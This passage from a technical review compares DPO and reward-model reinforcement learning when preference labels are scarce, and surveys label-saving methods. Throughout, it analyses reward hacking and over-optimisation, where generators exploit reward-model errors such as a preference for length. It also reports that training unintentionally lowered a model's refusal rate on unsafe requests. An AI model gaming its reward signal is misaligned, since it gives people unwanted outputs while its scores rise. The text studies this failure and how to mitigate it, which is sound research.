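- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a sets the early gain and b sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into it. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-N. True reward then peaks at 1.0 when the KL divergence is 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 outputs. A worse reward model with b = 0.5 peaks at only 0.5, at a KL divergence of 1 (the best of about six). Picking the best of 150 with this model would bring no gain at all.

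More labels gave higher true rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped a lot, but making four passes over the same data didn't. The 2,000 threshold isn't fixed, since the newer language models that Razin and colleagues tested ranked 75% of unseen chat pairs correctly after training on 2,000 pairs.

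Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons a higher score may not mean equally better output. The first is random error in the scores. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, about half of any gain in score is real, and if their variance is twice as large, about a third is. Random error slows progress but would not make true reward fall. The second is error that grows as the outputs change, and true reward falls only when this happens. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model gives them higher scores, and the generator then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

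### How far a few labels can take a generator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a generator should move when its reward model has learned from M pairs. In their simplified model, the average gain in true reward is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here, s is the standard deviation of true reward across outputs, K is the KL divergence from the reference model, and p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt.

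The formula resembles the one for the best of N draws from a normal distribution, which lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. A KL divergence of K from the reference model allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K outputs. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M outputs, of which a share p is relevant. The smaller of these two pools sets the limit, so once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving the policy further from the reference model risks over-optimisation.

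Ten times as many labels therefore justify only log 10, or 2.3, more KL divergence. Doubling the achievable gain takes far more labels, because pM must rise to its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest true reward grew in line with √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a generator, and the smallest data set covered just two prompts, with 300 pairs each. The theory treats the quality of each output as independent, so a label gives no information about outputs that nobody compared. Real reward models generalise to such outputs, so the formula is more useful as a reason for caution than for setting K.

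### When training changes the outputs

The outputs the reward model scores also change during the second stage. *HPSv3++* (2026) shows this for HPSv3, an image reward model whose training data came largely from older generators. As reinforcement learning proceeded, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for images of the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82. Some of the drop occurred because the images had become more alike, but HPSv3 also seems to separate unfamiliar images less clearly. After HPSv3's successor had trained on pairs from the newer generator Qwen-Image, the spread of scores for Qwen-Image's images doubled from 2.79 to 5.63. For an older generator already in the data, the spread rose only from 3.53 to 3.65.

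GRPO rescales each group's scores, so training does not slow when their spread shrinks. If the reward model's errors stay the same size, they make up a larger share of each update.

The final successor reward model trained on about 200,000 new labelled pairs and on unlabelled images from different stages of reinforcement learning. Twelve annotators compared Qwen-Image models trained against the two reward models on 100 prompts, and they preferred images from the model trained against the successor 77.5% of the time. This shows that even a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of labels can become outdated, though the test doesn't separate the effect of the new labels from that of the unlabelled images. A project with 2,000 labels has much less varied data to train on.

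### The KL penalty, early stopping and ensembles

The KL penalty is the usual protection against reward hacking, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, generators trained with and without the penalty had the same true reward, and the penalty only made them stop at a smaller divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. Either way, the developer has to decide how far to let the generator move from its starting point, and can't use the reward model's score to decide because it keeps rising after the true reward has peaked.

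An ensemble is several reward models trained on the same pairs from different random starting points. Where their scores differ widely, the data probably do not determine the score, so the second stage can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for the disagreement. Suppose three models score output A at 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and output B at 3.2, 0.1 and 0.0. B has the higher average, 1.1 against 1.0, but only because of one model's score. Using the lowest score favors A, at 0.9 against 0.0.

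Ensembles take fairly little extra compute to train, since each member can start from the same pre-trained network. They have reduced over-optimisation in experiments with clean labels and with 25% of labels flipped, but they cannot correct an error that all the members share. If annotators happen to prefer the longer output in most of 2,000 pairs, every member is likely to learn to score longer outputs higher. One paper that Aouad and colleagues cite is subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

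### Why β may fail to restrain DPO

In DPO, β is supposed to keep the generator near the reference model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that it can fail to do so, and a single preference pair illustrates why.

Take two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model, with a single label in favour of the first. The DPO loss is −log σ(β · gap), where the gap is the difference between the two log-ratios. With β = 1, training might go as follows:

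| Gap | Probability of the preferred output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

The DPO loss never reaches a minimum, because widening the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected outputs always lowers it further. A larger β makes the loss flatten out at a smaller gap, which slows training, but in the limit of training the model never produces the rejected output, whatever the value of β.

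Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, give an example in which two outputs have rewards of 9 and 8 out of 10. DPO's optimum discards the second output, although it is nearly as good as the first. If these are Bradley–Terry rewards, a judge would choose the better output 73% of the time, and the ideal generator at β = 1 would also produce it 73% of the time. The judge would choose the worse output the other 27% of the time, and DPO, trained on that single label, would discard the better one.

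A reward model trained on the same pair has the same loss, so in principle its reward gap also grows forever, and no KL penalty can offset an infinite reward. In practice, training stops at some finite gap. If the gap is 2, the second stage settles at a probability of 88% for the preferred output with β = 1, or 73% with β = 2, and stays there however long it runs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises the argument by saying that training without the learned reward loses an important source of regularisation.

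DPO would also give 88% if training stopped when its implicit-reward gap was 2, so the advantage of two stages is practical. Developers can decide when to stop fitting the labels and, separately, how far to move the generator, whereas a DPO training run fits the labels and moves the generator at the same time.

Azar and colleagues' alternative, IPO, maximises the probability that the generator's output beats one from a fixed comparison generator, minus a KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log[P/(1 − P)], which becomes infinite when every label agrees. For one pair, the IPO loss is

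(β · gap − 1/2)²,

which is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β). In the example, that means 62% for the preferred output with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 0.1, so β has an effect again. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, Azar and colleagues also showed in a small synthetic test that DPO can overfit where IPO does not. But IPO aims for the same gap whether an output is slightly or much better, and it does not prevent the other failures of direct methods.

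### When preferred outputs become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs, measured relative to a reference model, so it can fall while both outputs become less probable. The lost probability goes to outputs that nobody compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

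DPO can make the preferred reply less likely, even when it trains on a single prompt. In one experiment, researchers used DPO to train three language models on a prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token replies. The preferred token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. IPO produced similar results.

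A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the last layer's weights are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". Training moves the hidden representation in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 0). One unit of movement changes the three scores by −1, −2 and +2. The score of "No", the preferred reply, rises relative to that of "Never", but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both. A reward model could make the same kind of mistake if its representations of the three replies were arranged this way.

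The more alike the two outputs in a pair are, the greater the risk. Razin and colleagues measure similarity from the hidden representations. Let H₁ be the sum of these over the tokens of the preferred output, and H₂ the same sum for the other. Their score is

H₁ · H₂ − H₁ · H₁,

and high values predict displacement. The practical consequences can be severe. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of preferred outputs. With only 2,000 pairs, though, throwing some away is expensive.

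*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test data, where the probabilities of preferred and rejected outputs both fell sharply.

A fall in the probability of the preferred outputs is not always harmful, however. Developers often train the reference model on these outputs first. The average log-ratio on them is then approximately −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the generator differs from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They found that win rates at first improved as these probabilities fell, then declined. A developer who sees the preferred outputs becoming less likely therefore needs to check what the generator produces in their place.

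### Outputs missing from the data

Even if the generator fits every pair perfectly, the DPO loss may not determine how often it produces other outputs. Suppose that all the comparisons are between A and B, and that C never appears in the data:

| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 |
| Generator 1 | 78.4% | 19.6% | 2% | 0.19 |
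| Generator 2 | 8% | 2% | 90% | 3.2 |

Both generators produce A four times as often as B, so their DPO losses are identical. But Generator 2 produces C 90% of the time, and nobody knows whether C is any good. The second stage of the two-stage method would distinguish the two, because it samples from the generator and penalizes KL divergence. With β = 1, Generator 2 would need about 3 more points of average reward than Generator 1 to offset its larger penalty, though the reward model might wrongly give C that much.

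Song and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Gopalan and colleagues, proved that an implicit reward can be close to the true one while its generator is far from the reference model. They argue that DPO can fail unless the data have very broad coverage. Gopalan and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether DPO training would reach such a generator. Training starts at the reference model and moves in small steps, which makes that outcome unlikely, but likelihood displacement shows that training can move in that direction. Gopalan and colleagues also give a three-response example in which DPO fails even though the reference model produces every response equally often.

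One proposed fix replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratio π/π₀ instead of its logarithm and then subtracts 1. In the example, the χ² divergence is 0.35 for Generator 1 and about 40 for Generator 2, so it penalises large moves towards rare outputs much more heavily than the KL divergence does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that the resulting direct method is provably robust to over-optimisation, unlike standard DPO.

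### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues looked in direct methods for the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, trying seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

All three methods over-optimised. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well. With a weak KL constraint, most 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse while training on pairs they had never seen, so memorising repeated examples cannot be the whole explanation. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and its largest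 model showed little or no decline.

Some of the over-optimisation involved summary length. The implicit reward correlated more closely with length in smaller models and in models with tighter KL constraints. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation.

DPO showed the same peak and decline in a 2026 comparison by He and colleagues. A developer with few labels usually makes several passes over them, and so has more opportunities to train past the peak.

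### Wrong labels

In both methods, a wrong label gains influence as training proceeds, because both use the logistic loss. This loss gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks against their labels, so a mislabelled pair with a margin of −3 gets as much weight as 20 correctly labelled pairs with a margin of 3.

The effect of a wrong label may differ between the methods. DPO is more likely to learn the particular words of an output, so one wrong label may do little more than make a good reply rarer. A reward model is more likely to apply the error to similar outputs, and the second stage then trains the language model to repeat it, unless correct labels on similar outputs outweigh the wrong one.

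In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) tested both methods for training generators to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs of reviews. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and then flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table gives the average sentiment score of the generated reviews.

| | Clean labels | 40% flipped | 40% flipped, corrected loss |
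|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

DPO coped better here, contrary to the idea that it memorises wrong labels more easily. Its final score was 0.88, but its scores at intermediate checkpoints ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, so the gap between the methods could depend on when training stopped. IPO finished at 0.82 despite its regularisation. Real labelling errors are less damaging than random flips of clear-cut pairs, because people mostly mislabel pairs whose outputs are about equally good.

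The corrected loss, for a known share ε of flipped labels, is

[(1 − ε) · loss as labelled − ε · loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. It works for DPO and reward models alike, but it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as clean labels would. To estimate this factor, suppose that each pair has a right answer and that two judges make independent mistakes at the same rate. If they agree on a share A of pairs, then (1 − 2ε)² equals 2A − 1. The agreement rates from earlier projects give:

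| Data | Agreement | Extra data needed | What 2,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human motion | 84% | 1.5 times | about 1,360 clean labels |
| ImageReward | 65% | 3.3 times | about 610 |
| MusicLM users | 60% | 5 times | about 400 |

These are rough figures, since much of the disagreement about music is a difference in taste.

The correction also has a drawback when labels are few. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the gradient weight of every pair, so the weight never falls to zero, and the generator keeps widening the margin even on pairs that it already ranks correctly. A simpler version of the loss adds the reversed term instead of subtracting it. For one pair, this version is lowest at a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε], or 2.2 when ε = 0.1, and widening the margin further raises the loss. In the film-review test, the simpler version raised PPO's score from 0.78 to 0.87 but lowered DPO's from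 0.88 to 0.83.

### Computing and tuning costs

DPO's reputation for being cheap comes mostly from the comparison with PPO, which keeps four networks in memory. A rough count for a generator with 7 billion parameters shows the difference. Training a network with the common Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes, while a frozen network takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 gigabytes. If all the networks are the same size, the totals before counting intermediate results are:

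| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | generator | reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO | generator | reference model, reward model | 140 GB |
| PPO | generator, value function | reference model, reward model | 252 GB |

GRPO therefore needs only slightly more memory than DPO, but it still has to generate new outputs throughout training, which is slow for large generators. The two methods nevertheless took similar computing time in Tong and colleagues' image experiments, where DPO's pairs also came from newly generated images.

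Reinforcement learning has more settings that can be chosen badly than DPO does. Gopalan and colleagues list β, the clipping range and the learning rate, as well as measures to control reward hacking, noisy gradients and response length. In Xu and colleagues' programming tests, basic PPO made the model much worse, while better-tuned PPO improved it. DPO is still sensitive to β, the learning rate and when training stops.

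Most of the comparisons with small data sets used three random seeds, which is too few to measure well how much results vary between seeds.

Tuning can also use up labels. Rafailov and colleagues tried seven values of β and evaluated five checkpoints for each, or 35 candidates for every combination of method and model size. They could use GPT-4 as the judge, but if people had to judge each candidate on 200 comparisons, tuning would take 7,000 labels, more than three times as many as a typical small project has for training. The winning candidate may also be no better than the rest. If all 35 were equally good and each had its own 200 comparisons, the best would still appear about 7 percentage points better than average by luck.

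### Small test sets

A developer with 2,000 labels might set aside 200 to measure how often a reward model ranks new pairs correctly. If it gets 140 right, its measured accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval is about ±6 points, from 64% to 76%. Larger test sets narrow it slowly:

| Held-out pairs | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|
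| 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 200 | ±6.4 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 points |

Testing two models on the same pairs helps a little, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. Suppose they disagree on 40 of the 200, with one right on 25 and the other on 15. The first model leads by 5 points, but two equally accurate models would split at least this unevenly more than one time in ten. The uncertainty is greater if many pairs share a prompt, because such pairs are not independent. The developer should also keep all the pairs for a prompt together in either the training set or the test set, or the test will partly measure memorisation.

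Accuracy on held-out pairs is also a poor test for over-optimisation. Among DPO models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the accuracy of the implicit reward nor the training loss was clearly related to the model's win rate. In the two-stage method, held-out pairs measure how well the reward model judges the original outputs, but over-optimisation arises when it misjudges new ones.

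The reliable check is to have people compare outputs from different checkpoints, but this usually takes more labels than a small project can spare. If one checkpoint's true win rate against another is 55%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about 780 comparisons. With 200 comparisons, a project can reliably detect only large differences.

Developers can watch for some warning signs without labels. They can track the KL divergence and the average length of outputs, and check whether the members of an ensemble increasingly disagree. The results from *HPSv3++* suggest also tracking the spread of the reward model's scores for each prompt. A shrinking spread can mean that the outputs have become unfamiliar to the reward model, or that the generator is producing the same thing every time, so someone still has to look at the outputs.

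## How can a small set of labels be made to go further?

A developer who can collect only a few labels can choose the most informative pairs to label, use what networks have learned from other data, or generate more pairs automatically. Some techniques reportedly get good results from a small part of a data set, but they use the rest to choose that part, so they save computing time but no human effort.

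### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating another reply usually costs much less than paying someone to judge it. Han and colleagues therefore suggest generating many replies to each prompt and sending only the most informative pairs to annotators. Eight replies, for example, make 28 possible pairs. The method selects all the pairs to be labeled before any labeling begins, so annotators can label them in a single batch.

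To compare possible selections, Han and colleagues use the formula behind their error bounds for DPO. With n labels, the generator's shortfall is roughly proportional to

trace(I · Σ⁻¹) / n.

The matrix Σ measures how much information the chosen comparisons give about each direction in which the generator's parameters could change. The matrix I measures how much an error in each direction would alter the generator's outputs. A good selection of comparisons gives the most information about the directions in which errors would alter the outputs most.

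Suppose that a generator has two parameters, that each pair is informative about only one of them, and that errors in the first matter four times as much. If a share p of the labels goes to the first parameter, the shortfall is proportional to

4/p + 1/(1 − p).

The sum is lowest at p = 2/3, where it equals 9. An equal split gives 10, so the developer would need 11% more labels to reach the same result. If only a tenth of the pairs concern the first parameter, the sum is about 41, and the developer would need more than four times as many labels as at p = 2/3.

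Both matrices depend on the parameters of the best generator, which are not known in advance. Han and colleagues use the reference model's parameters instead. They prove that this works well if the reference model is close to the best generator, and in simulations it did almost as well as using the true values. Choosing pairs in proportion to how often the reference model produces each output worked badly, even with more labels.

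They also tried the method on GPT-2-large with only 175 pairs of film-review completions, labelled by a sentiment classifier. In one test they chose which 175 of 1,000 prompts to label, and in another they chose one pair from the eight replies to each of 175 prompts. Both times, DPO achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence with the chosen pairs than with arbitrary ones. The method also did better on Anthropic's dialogue data, but the two selections they report in detail contained 80,400 and 96,480 pairs, at least half of those available.

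This technique saves human labels. However, Han and colleagues designed it for DPO, and the best pairs for fitting a separate reward model could be different, because a reward model's errors affect the finished generator differently.

### Selecting from pairs that already have labels

Other techniques start with a large labelled data set and discard most of it. Two of them use opposite criteria for choosing which pairs to keep.

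In *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) propose a filter called FiFA. It favours pairs whose two images get very different scores from a reward model, and also favours prompts that are well written or unlike the others. They kept 5,000 of the roughly 850,000 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 and used them to train Stable Diffusion XL with Diffusion-DPO. In a human evaluation on 400 prompts, people preferred this model's images 54.8% of the time and those of a model trained on all the pairs 37.0% of the time. Training took 18 GPU hours instead of 1,760.

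But PickScore, the reward model that chose the pairs, was trained on the full Pick-a-Pic data, so someone still had to collect all 850,000 labels. FiFA greatly reduces the compute needed to run DPO and can remove harmful prompts, but it does not reduce the need for annotators.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, take a language model that has already been through preference training and compute its implicit reward for both replies in each pair. They keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest gap between the preferred and rejected replies, reasoning that DPO's gradient is larger on pairs that a model can barely tell apart.

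The tests of this method used four data sets of 61,000 to 385,000 preference pairs. DPO trained on the selected tenth of the pairs beat DPO trained on the full data on seven of eight win-rate measures. Part of the benefit seems to come from training on less data, since a random tenth also beat the full data on four of the eight. The selection was less useful for reward models, whose overall accuracy was lower with the selected pairs than with the full data on three of the four data sets.

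The smallest gaps include negative ones, where the selecting model scores the rejected response above the preferred one. If annotators make many mistakes, this method will tend to select the mislabeled pairs.

A simple calculation suggests that the most useful pairs lie between the two extremes. Suppose preferences depend on a single feature with a true weight of 1, and the developer wants to estimate this weight. If two outputs differ by d on the feature, their reward gap is d. The information in one label is d² · P(1 − P), where P is the chance that a judge prefers the better output.

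| Reward gap | Chance of preferring the better output | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |

A label adds little when the two outputs are nearly equal, because it is close to random, or when they are very unequal, because it is easy to predict. Both filters may therefore have worked by favouring pairs with moderate gaps. Most Pick-a-Pic pairs have small gaps, so a filter for large ones moves the selection towards the middle. Three of Qi and colleagues' four data sets have automatically generated labels, and in at least one of them, UltraFeedback, each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to a prompt. Those gaps tend to be large, so a filter for small ones also moves the selection towards the middle.

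Neither study discarded pairs from a set of only a few thousand. When Yang and colleagues selected fewer than 5,000 pairs, their results got worse, which they attribute to overfitting on too few prompts and images. A developer with 2,000 pairs would probably gain little from this kind of selection unless some of the labels are clearly wrong.

### Borrowing knowledge from a pre-trained network

A reward model needs fewer labels if it starts with features that already describe the outputs well. *DRAGON* takes this approach to scoring music. Its scorer uses CLAP, a network trained on pairs of sounds and text descriptions, to turn ten seconds of audio into 512 numbers. A kernel regression then predicts a piece's rating from the ratings of pieces with similar representations. Only the regression was trained on the 2,301 human ratings of 1,676 pieces.

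The scorer then labelled new music during training. Before each update, the generator produced two pieces for each prompt, and the scorer picked the better one. The generator then trained on the pair with the Diffusion-DPO loss or a related loss called KTO. KTO can also learn from good and bad examples that do not share a prompt, but it worked better with pairs. DPO did slightly better than KTO when both used such pairs.

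A frozen network also works well for text. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) fitted reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B to 1,000 preference pairs. Each reward model picked the best of 16 replies, and a stronger reward model scored the pick. Replies picked by a small network on top of the frozen language model scored 1.43 on dialogue and 0.78 on summaries, compared with 1.49 and 0.69 when the whole model was trained. So with 1,000 pairs, training all 8 billion parameters brought no consistent benefit.

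However, freezing the encoder limits what the reward model can learn. If the encoder's output omits something listeners care about, such as a singer's slightly wrong pitch, the last layer cannot recover it, no matter how many ratings it is trained on.

A developer can also use an existing scorer without collecting any labels. For music, the CLAP score measures how closely a piece matches its text prompt. Its correlation with human ratings on *DRAGON*'s rated pieces was only 0.194. A generator trained to raise the CLAP score still beat the original on the rating-based scorer for 68.7% of prompts. Training directly on the rating-based scorer raised this to 85.2%, although that figure overstates the improvement because the same scorer was used for both training and evaluation.

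*DRAGON* also builds rewards from examples of good work instead of human judgements. One version rewards music whose CLAP representation resembles those of captions from a licensed music library. A model trained with this reward won 78.3% of comparisons on the rating-based scorer, but only 49.7% when the captions came from a smaller and less consistent collection. In a listening test, a model trained on a suitable set of examples, without any preference labels, won about 61% of the votes for quality.

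For images, developers can choose from general scorers such as PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. These work if the developer wants what the scorer's annotators wanted. He et al. tested the effect of too narrow a scorer by using an aesthetics scorer to label new pairs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after an initial round of DPO. The aesthetics score rose from 5.42 to 5.53 and the ImageReward score from 0.072 to 0.094, but the HPSv2 score fell slightly. An aesthetics scorer does not use the prompt, so it cannot give a lower score to an attractive image that doesn't match it.

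General scorers are even less suitable for judging a particular style, a cultural detail or one client's taste. A developer can test a scorer by collecting a couple of hundred labels and counting how often its choices match them. If the match rate is close to 50%, the scorer can't replace the developer's own labels.

Borrowed encoders and scorers mainly help the two-stage method. DPO can benefit too if the scorer labels new pairs for it, as in *DRAGON*.

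### Making synthetic pairs

Synthetic pairs usually come from a language model that writes extra replies and another that judges them. Tao and colleagues skip the text altogether. Their method, LENS, works on the hidden representations that a small reward model takes as its inputs:

1. A language model reads each labelled reply, and LENS stores its representation.
2. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed version of its inputs, maps each representation to a region in a space of about 16 dimensions. An extra term in its loss keeps the preferred and rejected replies apart.
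3. LENS adds a little random noise to each compressed reply and decodes it into a new representation.
4. It pairs the real and synthetic versions of preferred replies with those of rejected ones, and the reward model trains on all of them.

Expanding 1,000 labelled dialogue pairs eightfold with LENS raised the best-of-16 score from 1.43 to 2.20. On summaries, the score rose from 0.78 to 1.48. The best reward models trained on synthetic text scored 1.93 on dialogue and 1.23 on summaries. With only 100 real pairs, a fourfold expansion with LENS still raised the dialogue score from 0.68 to 0.93.

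LENS adds the assumption that a reply very similar to a preferred one would also be preferred, but it adds no new information about people's preferences. The assumption stops the reward model from relying on accidental details of individual replies. Results depend heavily on the amount of noise. At a fourfold expansion, the dialogue score was about 1.96 with a noise variance of 0.01, but 1.63 with a variance of 0.001 and 1.51 with a variance of 1. Adding noise directly to the original representations, without the autoencoder, gave little or no benefit.

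Tao and colleagues prove that a synthetic pair keeps the original pair's reward gap, minus a small amount that grows with the noise and the autoencoder's errors. A pair with a large gap therefore stays in the right order, but one with a small gap may not.

Surprisingly, LENS beat synthetic text even though a well-trained reward model had labelled the text pairs, which added outside knowledge. The result may depend on the setup. Tao and colleagues used the reward models to choose replies for ordinary supervised training, but did not use them for reinforcement learning. In 61% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the language model trained on replies chosen with LENS.

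LENS saves labels and computing time, but only for the two-stage method. It doesn't work with DPO because its synthetic replies have no tokens, and DPO needs the probability of every token in a reply.

*GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) instead can turn one human label into several training pairs. Its reward model is a language model that compares two answers in writing and then names the better one. For each labelled pair of answers, the model writes several judgements without access to the label. Judgements that agree with the label count as good and the rest as bad, and every good judgement forms a training pair with every bad one. If two of five judgements are right, one human label produces six training pairs. The reward model then trains on these pairs with a version of DPO.

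This version gives more weight to pairs in which the model was confident of both judgements. Confident correct judgements have level 2, hesitant correct ones 1, hesitant wrong ones −1 and confident wrong ones −2. The weight is

log(1 + exp(α · difference in level)).

With α = 1, a pair of confident judgements has a weight of 4.0, and a pair of hesitant ones has a weight of 2.1. A comparison produces no pairs if all five judgements are right, so the extra training concentrates on comparisons that the model gets wrong at least once.

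Zhao and colleagues used their method, GFRIEND, to train Llama 3 8B on 3,000 pairs and report an accuracy of 80.4% on RewardBench. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same pairs scored 61.2%. The gap probably overstates the benefit, because that reward model scored 46.7% and 44.2% on two other tests, which is worse than guessing. Llama 3 8B without this training is a better comparison, and it scored 65.0% on RewardBench. On a set of medical questions it scored 51.0%, while GFRIEND reached 83.0% after training on 3,000 medical pairs.

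GFRIEND draws on the language model's existing knowledge of a subject, so human labels are needed only to identify which lines of reasoning lead to the right answer. It is therefore more promising for medical advice than for taste in music, where people may not be able to give reasons for their choices. It helps the two-stage method, or any other method that has to judge new outputs. But writing out a judgement takes much longer than computing a score, which matters when the second stage needs thousands of judgements.

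### Asking people during training

Labels are more useful when they concern outputs that the generator currently produces. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, collect them throughout training. Their method improves Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt at a time:

1. The generator makes 64 or 128 images.
2. A person marks each one as good or bad and picks the best.
3. A small network learns a representation in which the good images are close to the best one and the bad images are far from it.
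4. Each image's reward is its similarity to the best image, and the generator trains on these rewards with DDPO.
5. The next batch starts from random noise similar to the noise that produced the good images, with half of the batch based on the best image.

With HERO, the share of normal-looking hands generated for the prompt "1 hand" rose from 11.9% to 34.2% after 1,152 judgements. D3PO, the direct method that also trains on freshly labelled images, reached 33.3% after about 5,000, so HERO needed less than a quarter of the feedback. But the D3PO figure comes from that method's own paper, and the people judging the images in each study may have had different standards for a normal hand.

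HERO used 512 judgements for each of four other prompts. The table gives the share of images that met the requirements, averaged over three people who each trained and judged their own model.

| Subject | Original generator | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 81% |
| Black cat in a cardboard box | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 41% | 28% | 91% |
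| Mountains from a train window | 41% | 94% | 99.5% |

For the mountains, rewriting the prompt achieved almost as much without any labels. It is worth trying this before collecting feedback.

Hiranaka and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on the narcissus prompt, using a new sample of images. Success rose from 40% to 78% when they gave good images a reward of 1 and bad ones 0. The learned similarity score raised it to 91%. So most of the improvement came from fresh labels and better starting noise, but the learned reward also helped, because it distinguishes nearly the best images from barely acceptable ones.

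HERO's similarity score acts as a small reward model, although Hiranaka and colleagues describe the method as avoiding reward-model training. It scores only images that the person has just judged, so errors on unfamiliar outputs, the usual cause of reward hacking, are less likely. But every image used in training needs a human judgement, whereas an ordinary reward model can score as many new images as the developer wants.

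The improvements sometimes carry over to related prompts. After training on one prompt to avoid nudity, 87.0% of the generator's images for 14 other risky prompts were safe, up from 57.5%. These tests used the saved starting noise as well as the new generator, so the generator accounts for only part of the improvement. Someone also has to be available between rounds, which is easier to arrange for one designer with a particular goal than for a project that depends on a labelling company.

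### Letting the generator label its own outputs

A generator's implicit reward can also label new pairs, and He and colleagues built this into a loop for image generators called SAIL:

1. Train the generator with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2.
2. Generate eight images for each of 10,000 new prompts.
3. Compute each image's implicit reward by comparing the prediction errors of the current generator and the original one, averaged over ten random draws of noise.
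4. Turn the highest- and lowest-scoring images for each prompt into a new preference pair.
5. Mix these pairs with some of the human-labelled ones, at a ratio of 0.25 human pairs to each generated pair.
6. Train with Diffusion-DPO again, using the current generator as both the starting point and the new reference model.
7. Repeat from step 2 with 20,000 new prompts.

Three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 used 50,000 unlabelled prompts and about 400,000 generated images. The table shows average scores on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

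| Training | Human pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetics | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.62 | −0.013 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 50,000 | 20.80 | 0.072 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| SAIL, one round | 50,000 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 5.46 | 26.49 |
| SAIL, two rounds | 50,000 | 20.95 | 0.173 | 5.47 | 26.65 |
| SAIL, three rounds | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| Diffusion-DPO | about 800,000 | 21.07 | 0.206 | 5.48 | 26.57 |

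After three rounds, SAIL did better than DPO trained on the full data on three of the four measures and slightly worse on PickScore. The pattern was the same after two rounds on a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL.

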